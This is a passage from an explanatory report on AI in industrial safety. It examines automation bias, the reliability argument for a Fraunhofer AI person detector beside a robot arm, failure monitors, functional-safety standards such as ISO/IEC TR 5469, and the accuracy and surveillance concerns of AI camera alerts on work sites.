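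Workload limits need to allow for the time each check takes. At the limit of one alarm every ten minutes, one-minute checks would take 2.4 hours a day, and ten-minute checks would take all 24 hours. The gauge experiment suggests that other work would suffer even between alerts.

### AI advice in simulated control rooms

Two recent experiments are closer to industrial work. In both, participants dealt with faults such as a failed pressure controller in a simulated formaldehyde plant.

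Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 participants working with or without an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended specific actions. The system reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the plant's state. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a decision aid for abnormal events at a nuclear plant and made 25% fewer errors.

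Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group had no special support. The second had an alarm system that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI advice. Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of the AI. In the hardest scenario, which included an alarm flood, participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down. The researchers also searched the simulator's logs for signs, such as reaction times and silenced alarms, that could predict whether someone was about to fail.

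In all three scenarios the fault was in the plant. Neither experiment was designed to measure what happens when the AI recommends the wrong valve, the kind of error that the radiologists and nurses handled so badly. A control-room trial that measures only the benefits of correct advice gives little indication of the risk from automation bias.

HSE's ThinkSHARP project on cognitive offloading may fill part of this gap. Its survey closed on April 17, 2026, and respondents could volunteer for a follow-up interview (HSE, 2026). The AI Security Institute is funding the project through its Challenge Fund, and HSE lists the research among its work for 2026/27. A survey can show how often engineers use AI and for what, but people are poor judges of how often they accept wrong advice, so measuring that would take an experiment.

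### From students to trained staff

Students can stand in for professionals in some tasks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks. A fourth, with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, supported the earlier findings. But carrying out a common task correctly is different from deciding whether to believe an alarm at the end of a quiet night shift.

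Rein and colleagues' data include one study of certified air traffic controllers. An aid that was right 67% of the time made almost no difference to them, and one that was right 75% of the time helped moderately. This fits a crossing point somewhere below 70%, but it is only one study. The less reliable aid also missed conflicts, while the better one gave false alarms but missed nothing, so false alarms did not stop the controllers from benefiting.

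The biggest difference between the laboratory and an industrial site is how often hazards occur. The students in the gauge experiment faced 40 failures in 40 minutes and learned after each trial whether they had been right. A site with four real hazards a year would take ten years to have as many, and its staff might never learn about some of their mistakes. Training and knowledge of the plant should make the staff better than students at interpreting an alert, but long periods without a real hazard could make them worse at noticing one. A one-hour experiment can't show which effect is larger.

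## An AI person detector beside a robot arm: testing a reliability claim

A person beside a moving robot arm has no time to read an alert and decide whether to believe it, so a safety function stops the arm automatically when it detects someone. This removes the slow and fallible human response, but it also means that nobody checks the detector, and the arm keeps moving if the detector misses a person.

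Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues are developing such a detector at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich. Their paper, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026), reports a poor test result, gives a numerical target and argues that the detector could still meet it, so readers can check each step.

### The robot cell and its target

The researchers' laboratory imitates a production hall with a robot arm in the middle. Workers walk around it, sometimes carrying toolboxes, and driverless vehicles deliver goods. The arm must stop for people but keep working when a vehicle approaches, because the researchers don't consider a collision between the vehicle and the arm a safety hazard. A simple light barrier would stop the arm for both, so the AI model has to distinguish people from vehicles.

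Three ceiling cameras film the area from different angles and record colour and depth. If a worker's box blocks one camera's view, another may still see the worker.

The researchers also listed the conditions in which the detector has to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. These include lighting, dust, temperature and the range of human body sizes. The domain covers people who walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres per second, and accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. A worker who runs to catch a falling part is probably outside these limits, so a reliability claim based on them would not cover that worker.

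The researchers set their target using the performance levels in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which run from PL a, the least demanding, to PL e. Like the SIL bands, these levels limit dangerous failures per hour, to fewer than 10⁻⁵ for PL b, 10⁻⁶ for PL d and 10⁻⁷ for PL e. After a risk assessment, the researchers required PL b for the model's misses. That limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation.

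Conventional equipment can do far better on this measure. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour for the detection part of a Siemens emergency-stop circuit, about 1/11,000 of the PL b limit. The comparison overstates the emergency stop's advantage, however, because its figure covers only component failures and an emergency stop doesn't have to recognise people.

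### From a 25% miss rate to nine frames

The researchers tested the model on 2,520 video frames in which they had marked people 7,532 times. It missed 1,897 of these, or about 25%. They had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people partly hidden or fully covered by clothing, so the miss rate in ordinary work may well be lower. But even a rate of 1% per frame would be far from the target.

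Their argument is that the arm does not have to depend on a single frame. If the model misses a person in 25.18% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance that it misses the person in n consecutive frames is

0.2518ⁿ.

For eight frames this is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and for nine it is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. Since the second figure is below 10⁻⁵, the researchers concluded that combining nine frames would meet PL b. They added, and repeated in their summary, that this works only if the frames are statistically independent, with no systematic errors.

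The same formula also gives an implausible result. Over twelve frames, or 1.2 seconds of video at ten frames a second, the figure would fall below 10⁻⁷, the limit for PL e. A model that missed a quarter of the people in its test would then qualify for PL e, the highest performance level.

### A chance per entry is not a rate per hour

The formula gives the chance of missing a person on one entry into the monitored area, while PL b limits dangerous failures per hour, so the result depends on how often people enter.

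Suppose people enter six times an hour. With nine frames, the expected number of missed entries is 6 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, more than twice the limit. Ten frames would reduce it to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the limit. Nine frames are enough only if people enter at most twice an hour, and a busy cell with 60 entries an hour would need 12 frames.

If the whole safety function has to meet PL b, failures of the cameras, the computer and the arm's brakes also count towards the 10⁻⁵ limit. If they accounted for half of it, the model would need 11 frames at six entries an hour.

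These corrections are easy to make if the frames are independent, because each extra frame cuts the miss rate to a quarter.

### Errors that repeat in every frame

A worker who crouches to tie a shoe looks nearly the same in all nine frames, so the detector can miss the worker in every one. The pillar in front of the camera in the first section can cause the same kind of failure.

Kurzidem and colleagues found this kind of error in their own tests, for example when a person bent down to tie a shoe or when a person's box hid most of their body. They sorted the safety-critical cases into three groups: people who are partly or fully hidden, unusual poses, and unexpected appearance, such as a fire-protection suit. Most public training images show people standing or walking, which may explain the trouble with unusual poses. The nine-frame argument therefore doesn't yet hold for this detector under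 the researchers' own condition. They left solutions to the next round of development.

Even a small share of such cases defeats the argument. If 1% of entries involve a posture that the model never recognises, it misses at least those entries, however many frames it combines. At six entries an hour, this is 0.06 misses an hour, or 6,000 times the PL b limit. To meet the limit, such postures would have to occur in fewer than one in 600,000 entries.

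The 25% miss rate can't show how serious this problem is, because very different detectors could produce it. One detector might miss every person in a random quarter of frames. Another might always recognise three quarters of people and never recognise the rest. Both would have a 25% miss rate on a large test set, but over nine frames the first would miss about four people in a million every time, while the second would still miss one in four.

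Testers could tell these detectors apart by counting whole entries. They would film each person from when they enter the area and record a miss if the model fails to detect them in time. By the formula from the first section, supporting a miss rate below one in 600,000 with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million independent entries without a miss. At six entries an hour, that is about 34 years of continuous filming. A smaller test could still show whether the model tends to miss particular people, clothes or postures, which matters more at this stage than the exact rate.

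### Waiting costs distance, and stopping early costs production

A person keeps moving while the detector combines frames. At ten frames a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in that time. If the arm then needs another half second to stop, the person covers a further 0.8 metres. The monitored area would therefore have to begin at least 2.2 metres from the arm's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand.

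A faster camera would shorten the wait. At 30 frames a second, nine frames take 0.3 seconds, in which the person walks about half a metre. But frames taken closer together are more alike, so the independence assumption becomes even less realistic.

The arm would usually stop sooner. The formula counts a miss only if the model misses the person in all nine frames, so it assumes that the arm stops as soon as the model detects a person in any frame. With a 25% miss rate and independent frames, that would usually be the first or second frame. The layout still has to allow for the full 0.9 seconds, because the reliability claim includes people whom the model detects only in the ninth frame.

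Stopping on a single detection makes false stops more likely. Suppose the model wrongly detects a person in 0.1% of empty frames. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, it would stop the arm 36 times an hour. Requiring more than one detection would reduce false stops, but the system would miss more people. The table assumes independent errors, a 25% miss rate and separate blocks of nine frames.

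| Detections needed in nine frames | People missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 in a million | 36 an hour |
| Two | 113 in a million | One every 7 hours |
| Three | 1,400 in a million | One every 3,000 hours |

Requiring two detections would make false stops tolerable, but at six entries an hour the system would miss people at almost 70 times the PL b limit. Kurzidem and colleagues concentrated on misses because a miss can lead to a collision, but false stops also matter in a factory. Workers who have to restart the arm 36 times an hour would have a strong motive to bypass the detector, as the superintendent at Upper Big Branch did with a methane monitor.

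The false-stop figures also assume that false detections are independent from frame to frame. A coat on a hook that looks like a person could trigger a detection in every frame, so requiring two or three detections would not prevent a false stop.

### A motion detector as a fallback

Kurzidem and colleagues added a conventional motion detector, which looks for movement in the colour and depth images without using a trained model. It is meant to catch people the model misses because they are partly hidden, in an unusual pose or strangely dressed. This is more promising than adding frames, because a pose that makes the model miss someone doesn't necessarily hide their movement.

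The two methods also share weaknesses. They use the same cameras, so glare or a dirty lens could affect both. Both the model and the motion detector may miss a person who crouches and keeps still. If any movement stops the arm, every delivery vehicle will stop it, which the researchers wanted to avoid. If the system instead ignores movement that the model has labelled as a vehicle, it won't protect a person the model has mislabelled as one.

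The factory's safety claim would also depend mainly on the fallback, the motion detector. If the model never recognises the person in 1% of entries, the motion detector can miss no more than about one in 6,000 of those people if the system is to meet PL b at six entries an hour. Relying on the motion detector might be an advantage, because engineers know how to assess conventional software, but they would have to test it on exactly the people whom the model fails to recognise.

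### Working down from the system target

Kurzidem and colleagues think it is impossible to derive definite requirements for a model's performance at the outset, so they recommend a cycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles. Developers set provisional requirements, collect data, choose and test a model, and look for ways to deal with its errors. They repeat these steps until they have enough evidence, or renegotiate the requirements if they can't meet them. The cycle makes it easier to find unexpected problems, but developers need fresh test data each time, because retesting a model on the same frames they used to fix its errors will make it look better than it is.

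In the aviation example from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a detector warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. This example works in the opposite direction, starting with the system's target and deriving the requirement for each image in five steps.

1. The safety assessment allows the warning to fail at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the failures that could cause the warning to fail, divides this allowance between the parts. The detector may miss a sign on at most 4 in 10,000 flights. With two signs on an average flight, this leaves 2 misses in 10,000 for each sign.
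3. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time determine how long the detector has. At 30 knots, with the sign 85 metres away, there are about 1.2 seconds to spare, enough for 12 images.
4. The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images.
5. The binomial formula then gives the highest miss rate per image that satisfies the limit, which is about 12.4%. The requirement is set at 10% to leave a margin.

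At a 10% miss rate, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 5 in 100,000, which is a quarter of the permitted rate. Testers would need about 26,400 independent images to measure the miss rate accurately enough. This figure is on the high side because it comes from a formula that holds for any distribution of errors.

This derivation avoids several problems with the nine-frame argument. It accounts for how often the hazard occurs, allows only as much waiting time as the available distance permits, and doesn't rely on a single detection. It assumes that errors in successive images are independent. The paper acknowledges that they are not and uses the assumption only to set requirements. Testers would have to use real sequences of related images to verify that the system meets those requirements. Directly supporting the limit of 2 misses in 10,000 would take about 15,000 independent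 approaches to a sign without a miss.

The method leaves out false detections, which makes the requirements too optimistic, according to the paper. The warning is also only extra protection for pilots who are already looking for signs, whereas people near the robot arm may have no other protection.

For the robot arm, the same method would start with a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour and a rate of six entries an hour, which together allow one miss in 600,000 entries. If the arm stops after two detections in nine frames, the model can miss a person in at most about 14% of frames and still meet that target. It missed 25% in the difficult test. It might stay under 14% in ordinary conditions, but the developers would then have to show that the remaining misses don't all involve the same few postures.

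### Predicting when the detector is missing someone

Another way to deal with repeated errors is to add a run-time monitor, which gives a warning when the detector is probably wrong. The arm could then slow down or stop even when the detector has reported nobody.

Many such monitors look for unfamiliar images, but Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained theirs to predict missed people directly. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures how closely they agree. Poor agreement suggests that the detector has missed someone, so the monitor rejects the image.

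The researchers set the monitor to reject about 5% of images in which the detector had found everyone. They then measured the share of people the detector found in the images the monitor accepted.

| Test images | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar types, including cartoons and bad weather | 29.1% | 34.2% |

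In everyday photographs, the monitor cut the share of missed people from 35.7% to 15.5%. Three methods that look for unfamiliar images barely helped, at 65.1% to 65.5%. This suggests that a detector often misses people in ordinary scenes, which those methods would not flag.

The improvement was much smaller in bad weather, where the share of missed people fell by about a sixth. Zimmermann and colleagues state in their conclusion that the monitor also reaches about 85% on unfamiliar images, but their detailed results give an average of 34.2%. Cartoons and tattoos don't matter much in a factory, but the drop is a reason to test a monitor in the dust, steam and poor light of the site where it will work.

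Even the best result is far from what the robot arm needs. If 1% of entries involve a posture that the detector never recognises, the monitor could miss only about one in 6,000 of those entries. False alarms are also a problem, because rejecting 5% of good images at ten frames a second means 1,800 rejections an hour, and the arm could not stop for every one. Running a second large model also adds delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues had yet to measure. They suggest checking only some frames to save computing time, but a person could then walk further before the monitor responded.

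The monitor might be more useful for slowing the arm than for stopping it. It could also show developers which scenes to collect for the next round of training.

### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers

Engineers who want to use a learned detector in a safety function have little official guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, is the most direct source of it. The report describes methods and risks but sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the full text.

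The report classifies AI by its role, or "usage level". The examples below apply the levels to hazard detection.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A person detector that stops a robot arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model that checks whether a safety camera's lens is dirty |
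| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that helps engineers design a gas alarm |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An early warning that prevents some emergency shutdowns |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that counts people for production planning |

It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. The code libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, but a deep learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

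A model's level and class together determine what its developer may do. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, and the model may keep learning while in use. At every other level, the model must stop learning before it goes into service. Class II models must also meet extra requirements at these levels, and the report identifies no adequate set of methods for Class III. The Fraunhofer detector is at level A1, so its prospects depend on whether its developers can place the model in Class II.

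For a function that detects people, the report recommends a large test database, with its size based on the target failure rate and the required confidence. By that standard, 7,532 annotations would be far too few to support PL b, even if the model had missed none of them. The report also describes three ways to protect against a model's errors: a simpler non-AI back-up, a supervisor that keeps the system within safe limits, and several models that vote. The Fraunhofer motion detector is an example of a non-AI back-up.

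The boundary between levels C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system built to help operators when ships refuel with hydrogen. It estimates the size of a leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes flammable. If the concentration does become flammable, a separate conventional system shuts the operation down automatically. The researchers put their AI at level D because it can't interfere with the shutdown.

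Level C seems a better fit. Flehmig and colleagues want the forecasts to prevent emergency shutdowns, and the technical report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The choice matters because level D requires no additional methods for the AI. The forecast and the shutdown can also share hydrogen sensors, in which case they are not fully independent at either level.

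### Sensor standards, the coming specification and certificates

Kurzidem and colleagues also used IEC TS 62998, a technical specification for sensors that protect people near machinery. It applies to new kinds of sensor that older product standards, such as those for light curtains, don't fully cover. The researchers used it with ISO 13849-1 to assign a performance level to the model. But a performance level is only a target, so developers still have to show how often a trained model fails to recognise people.

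A new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should give more direct answers. Its first part contains requirements for AI in safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI errors, and for AI tools used in development. Engineers are to apply it together with existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The second part provides guidance and the third examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the working group brings together specialists in AI and in functional safety. BSI says the project is needed because existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes it difficult for industry to adopt AI.

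The specification, TS 22440, is not finished. Comments and voting on the committee draft of its third part closed on April 11, 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. Kurzidem and colleagues note in the Fraunhofer institute's edition of the study that developers cannot yet apply the document, although the institute has a seat on the working group.

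Until they can, a buyer should check what a certificate for an AI person detector covers. It might cover the camera and computer hardware, the company's software development process, or the trained model's ability to detect people under stated conditions. Only the last would address the worker tying a shoe. The certificate would also need to state the performance level, the permitted walking speed, the lighting and clothing covered, and the detector's maximum response time.

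A robot cell with certified parts can still have uncertified functions. The Siemens researchers protected the open side of a humanoid robot's cell with a light curtain and a safety controller. The robot could also stop for obstacles that it detected with its own laser scanner. The researchers kept this function running as additional protection but left it out of their safety claim because they had not established its performance level or its independence from other parts. A factory could treat an AI person detector the same way and rely on a fence or light curtain for the safety claim, but it would then have to accept the restrictions on movement that the AI was supposed to remove.

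## AI cameras on work sites: alerts without a reliability claim

Warehouses, construction sites and drilling rigs mostly use AI cameras in the way just described, as extra protection with no safety claim. Many products run on cameras the site already owns. Protex AI (2026), a vendor, advertises software that connects to existing CCTV and detects unsafe behaviour.

The analyst firm Verdantix compared ten vendors in *Where Vision Meets Intelligence* (2026). Their products check for missing protective equipment, unsafe behaviour and conditions, people in restricted areas, and dangerous driving. Under the more specific warehouse rules in *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a test set for AI models, people must keep their distance from working forklifts, loaded forklifts must travel in reverse, and any smoke, sparks or open flame is a violation.

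Vendors are also adding vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Site staff can then describe a hazard in a sentence instead of having an engineer program a rule for it.

### From the camera to the supervisor

*AI Eyes on the Rig*, an article in the oil-industry magazine JPT, describes how alerts travel on drilling rigs. In its example, two people take a shortcut through the swing radius of the tongs, the heavy wrenches that grip the drill pipe, while the crew looks away for 40 seconds. The table adds human review of the clip, which many sites also use.

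| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software finds people and equipment in each frame | Spray, poor light or a badly placed camera hides the person |
| Interpretation | Software works out whether the person is inside the danger zone and whether a load is moving | Most of the errors that cost the crew's trust start here |
| Filtering | A second AI program checks the event, gives it a risk level and attaches a clip | The program discards a true alert |
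| Review | Someone on site or at a remote centre watches the clip | The reviewer is busy, or dismisses a true alert |
| Message | A supervisor or driver receives a short summary | The people have already left the zone, or the tongs have hit them |
| Record | The system stores the event for safety meetings and investigations | The record leaves out everything the camera missed |

Security staff chose most of the camera positions, so the angles often suit a perimeter fence better than a rig floor. JPT recommends spending the first several weeks tuning the software to the site's lighting, camera angles and work patterns before adding more zones.

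If filtering and review take a minute, the alert about the tongs arrives after the 40 seconds are over, too late to protect the two people in the clip. It may still help a supervisor notice that people take the same shortcut every shift.

### How many companies use them

Surveys report wide use of AI in workplace safety, but most count every kind of AI, including chatbots that draft risk assessments. *The Safety Shift* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, surveyed 1,053 American safety leaders in February and March 2026. Extensive use was reported by 20%, moderate or limited use by 62%, pilots or exploration by 16%, and no use by 2%. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

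The American Society of Safety Professionals found that 86% of companies were exploring or implementing AI for safety, a figure that includes companies only researching the technology, according to EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026).

Figures for cameras alone are lower. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2025* (2025) asked 304 firms about their plans for 2026. Computer vision and video analytics were in wide use at 13% of them and in partial, growing use at 25%. Another 19% were running pilots and 25% had no plans. Verdantix's *Extract From The 2026 EHS Global Corporate Survey* (2026), based on a survey of 302 decision-makers, reports more AI pilots but still little widespread deployment. Of those respondents, 66% named inaccurate or invented output as a barrier.

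Managers seem to trust AI all the same. The software vendor VelocityEHS found that 75% of safety leaders trust AI-generated insights (EHS Today, *Safety Leaders Say They Trust AI-generated Insights*). Its survey of 1,008 safety professionals also found that trust was ahead of measurable returns (Canadian Occupational Safety, *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*).

### What the tests measured

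Most published tests score single photographs, although a site needs results per event. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) comes closer because it scores whole clips. The software flagged 85.2% of the clips that people had labelled unsafe. It missed some loads because the crane's hook was out of view, and it gave false alarms when a worker standing well behind a load appeared to be under it in the flat image. The clips were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software would work with dust, rain or a dirty lens.

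*Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) reports a 12% improvement in precision on 12 real construction videos. The three people who built the system judged its answers on the same videos they had used to develop it. They call a controlled study with independent reviewers their highest priority. Changing light caused intermittent false alerts about protective equipment.

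Violations are also harder to detect at a distance. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AVA-VLM*, trained a model to start with a coarse version of a site photograph and zoom in only where it needed detail. They measured performance with F1 scores, which combine recall and precision into one number out of 100. For missing protective equipment on distant workers, the zooming model scored 63.6, compared with 16.0 for a model that answered from the whole image. Over all violations, the scores were 75.1 and 62.0.

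A buyer can't tell from an F1 score how many violations a system misses. A system that scores 62 could catch 62% of violations, with 62% of its alerts correct, or catch 90% of violations, with 47% of its alerts correct.

### Why a worker and an excavator look like danger

General vision-language models often make the opposite error and flag far too much. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) examines why. Zhou erased the workers from construction photographs and made two copies of each, pasting one worker close to the excavator in one copy and well clear of it in the other. This produced 355 pairs of images that differed only in the worker's position. Zhou then asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, to label the images "hazard" or "safe".

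Qwen flagged 74% of the workers who were well clear, and InternVL flagged all of them.

The models detected both the worker and the distance. They gave the near image a higher hazard score than the far one in 79% and 73% of pairs, and Zhou could recover the worker's position from their internal signals. But position had too little influence on the answer. Adding a worker anywhere in the scene raised the hazard score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker next to the excavator in Qwen, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. The models had apparently learned to associate a worker and an excavator in the same picture with danger.

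Better cameras would not correct this kind of error. Zhou fed Qwen's own position signal into its decision, which worked better than moving the threshold. This raised the share of distant workers the model correctly called safe by 22 percentage points, to 58%, without making it miss more of the near ones. The model still flagged 42% of the distant workers, who were in no danger.

Edited images might exaggerate the problem, so Zhou also used 140 unedited photographs, half showing a violation in which a worker stood inside an excavator's operating radius. One model flagged 93% of the violations but also 89% of the harmless scenes. The photographs came from a collection with 70 violations and 654 harmless scenes that also contain a worker and an excavator. At the same rates, the model would flag about 65 violations and 582 harmless scenes across the full collection, so only one alert in ten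 would be correct.

Larger models may do better. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) compared eight leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on real safety cases. Google's Gemini models had the highest recall, and the others were competitive on construction sites. Newer models have since replaced several of the eight. Recall alone is a poor basis for choosing which model to buy, because a model that flags every photograph has a recall of 100%.

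### What follows from making no claim

Sites have good reason to keep such cameras advisory. Suppose a camera catches 85.2% of incursions, as in the suspended-load clips, the filter passes 95% of true alerts, and a supervisor acts correctly on 90% of those. If every message also arrives in time, the whole chain works 73% of the time. That is a risk reduction factor of 3.7, which is too low to support a claim of even ten.

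If a site makes no reliability claim for its AI camera alerts, no functional-safety standard sets a minimum detection rate or requires a proof test. By contrast, mine technicians must check methane monitors with a known gas mixture every 31 days. Without a required test, a warehouse camera that slips on its bracket can stay pointed at the wrong part of the floor until someone happens to notice.

A site could cheaply run its own test by switching off the machine and having people of different heights and in different clothes walk, crouch and carry boxes into the danger zone. By the formula from the first section, 29 detections in a row would support a miss rate below 10%, as long as the entries were varied enough to count as independent. Repeating a few of these entries each month would reveal a camera that had moved.

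The word "advisory" doesn't remove the duty to assess and control risks, which HSE applies to any AI that affects safety at work.

The greater danger is that the site relaxes its other controls. A lookout might stop 90% of the people who stray too close to an excavator. If the site replaces the lookout with the camera chain above, it is relying on the camera, whatever the contract calls it, and 27 incursions in 100 get through instead of 10. If the site keeps both and they fail independently, fewer than 3 in 100 get through.

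Safety managers' most common concern in the survey by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council was over-reliance on AI at the expense of human judgement, cited by 51%.

### Fewer violations, or fewer injuries?

The best argument for the cameras is that they detect hazards nobody was watching for. Sercan Esen, who runs the camera-software vendor Intenseye, makes this case in *How applied AI is changing manufacturing risk management*. Injury statistics count harm after it has happened, and periodic inspections miss most of what happens between them. The arithmetic supports him. A safety officer who spends one hour a day in a warehouse that runs around the clock sees about 4% of what happens there. A camera that caught half of the violations would record about twelve times as many as the officer could.

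It is harder to establish whether people then get hurt less often. JPT reports an 80% fall in safety violations at an offshore site near Abu Dhabi. The article gives no method for the count and carries an image from viAct, which sells such systems, so this is best treated as a vendor figure. It also measures violations rather than injuries. If the system itself does the counting, tuning alone can lower the count. Suppose a camera gives 1,000 alerts in its first month, 700 of them false. If engineers then eliminate 600 of the false alerts, the monthly count falls by 60% even if nobody on site behaves differently.

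Esen also cites a Verdantix study of 22 manufacturing sites that found a 129% return on investment over three years and $1.8 million in benefits, mainly from fewer injuries, deaths and shutdowns. The benefits come to about $27,000 per site per year. JPT quotes an American estimate that the average injury needing medical attention costs $48,000. Even if the whole benefit came from avoiding such injuries, each site would have avoided about one every 21 months.

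An effect of that size could be real and worth paying for, but it would be very hard to see in injury records. If each site had four such injuries a year, the total across the 22 sites would fall from 88 to about 76, a change that chance could easily produce. Companies may also buy cameras after an unusually bad year, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway. A convincing study would compare many sites with cameras to similar sites without them over several years, and take its injury counts from medical or insurance records.

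### Warnings to drivers

According to the British Safety Council's *Can AI eliminate workplace collisions?*, moving vehicles account for 15% of deaths at work in Britain. Cameras on the vehicle can warn the driver without a reviewer checking the alert first.

There is no time for a person to review an alert before it reaches a forklift driver. A forklift at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres every second. If the camera takes half a second to detect a person, the driver takes one second to react and the truck needs two metres to brake, the truck travels about six metres before it stops. In the 30 seconds a reviewer might spend on a clip, it would travel 83 metres.

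So the choice is between warning the driver at once and having the machine act by itself. HSE's survey of AI uses, described below, includes refuse trucks whose bin lifts won't operate while someone is in the danger zone. A site that relies on such a lock-out is using it as a safety function, so the previous section's questions about the robot arm also apply.

False alarms are also harder to deal with in a cab than in an office. A driver who is warned about 200 people on the far side of a barrier each shift will probably respond late when one of them steps out. Students in the gauge experiment also responded late when their aid gave many false alarms. Restricting the warning to people in the truck's path would help more than sending clips to a supervisor.

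Alerts about equipment can often wait for a human check. Some companies use AI to search inspection images of lorries and fairground rides for signs of a failing part. An engineer can take an hour over such an image, compare it with last month's and send someone to look. The check prevents needless repairs, and the delay reduces protection only slightly. There is also time to check an alert about a blocked fire exit, but not one about smoke.

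For earth-moving machinery, ISO 16001 sets performance requirements and tests for object detection systems and visibility aids, and ISO 21815 covers collision warning and avoidance. A buyer of an AI-based warning should still ask which postures, clothing and lighting its tests included.

### HSE's survey and two sandboxes

Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* how HSE gathered the 247 examples for its report on AI in regulated industries. About 150 came from an anonymous survey that HSE distributed mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024, and HSE staff supplied the rest. Computer vision made up 10.1% of the examples, and writing safety documents made up 25.1%. Volunteers on LinkedIn are not a representative sample, so these shares don't measure how common cameras are across British industry.

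The technology type was recorded as "don't know" for 23.5% of the computer-vision examples, which is worrying even in a small sample. Chambers and colleagues suggest that companies buy complete camera systems without realising that these contain a neural network. Such buyers are unlikely to ask what the network's training images left out.

HSE has also run two sandboxes, in which technology companies try out products with industry and the regulator. Work on the first was due to begin in April 2023 with six start-ups and seven construction and infrastructure companies, according to Construction Briefing's *Six startups selected for first regulatory sandbox for industrial safetytech*. One start-up, Machine Eye, uses AI to recognise people near machinery and predict how they will interact with it. HSE's *Sharing knowledge and new technologies* describes another, Plinx, which uses wireless sensors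 to restrict access to hazardous areas.

The second sandbox ran for three months. In it, Evercam, a construction-camera company, worked with partners such as Heathrow Airport and the insurer Zurich to test whether large language models could detect unsafe work in CCTV footage. Balmforth (2025), in *Smarter Regulatory Sandbox*, reports that the analysis was valuable but needed people to validate it. The tool was better at finding trends in how the site operated than at spotting objects such as missing protective equipment. Balmforth's slides give no detection rate, so the result mainly helps a site decide what to use the tool for. A weekly report on where vehicles and people keep crossing paths seems a safer first use than a live alarm.

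### When a safety alert becomes a disciplinary matter

Workers also object to how much they are monitored, and better detection would not remove that objection. At HSE's annual meeting in July 2025, Rob McGill, the national health and safety officer of the trade union Unite, complained of excessive AI monitoring in workplaces he had visited. According to British Safety Council's *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM*, HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, replied that monitoring was not "Big Brother" unless it was used for more than safety. She added that companies should consult unions in advance.

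It is difficult to keep safety monitoring separate from discipline, because a clip of someone without a helmet is both a safety record and evidence of misconduct. In one example from HSE's survey, supervisors review the alerts and the system takes no disciplinary action automatically. A supervisor who has watched the clip can still discipline the worker.

Disciplining workers based on alerts is also unfair when most alerts are false. One model wrongly flagged 89% of harmless excavator scenes, so counting its alerts per worker would mainly measure who worked near excavators. Workers who expect punishment also have a reason to stay out of view or turn the camera aside, which would make the system worse at detecting hazards.

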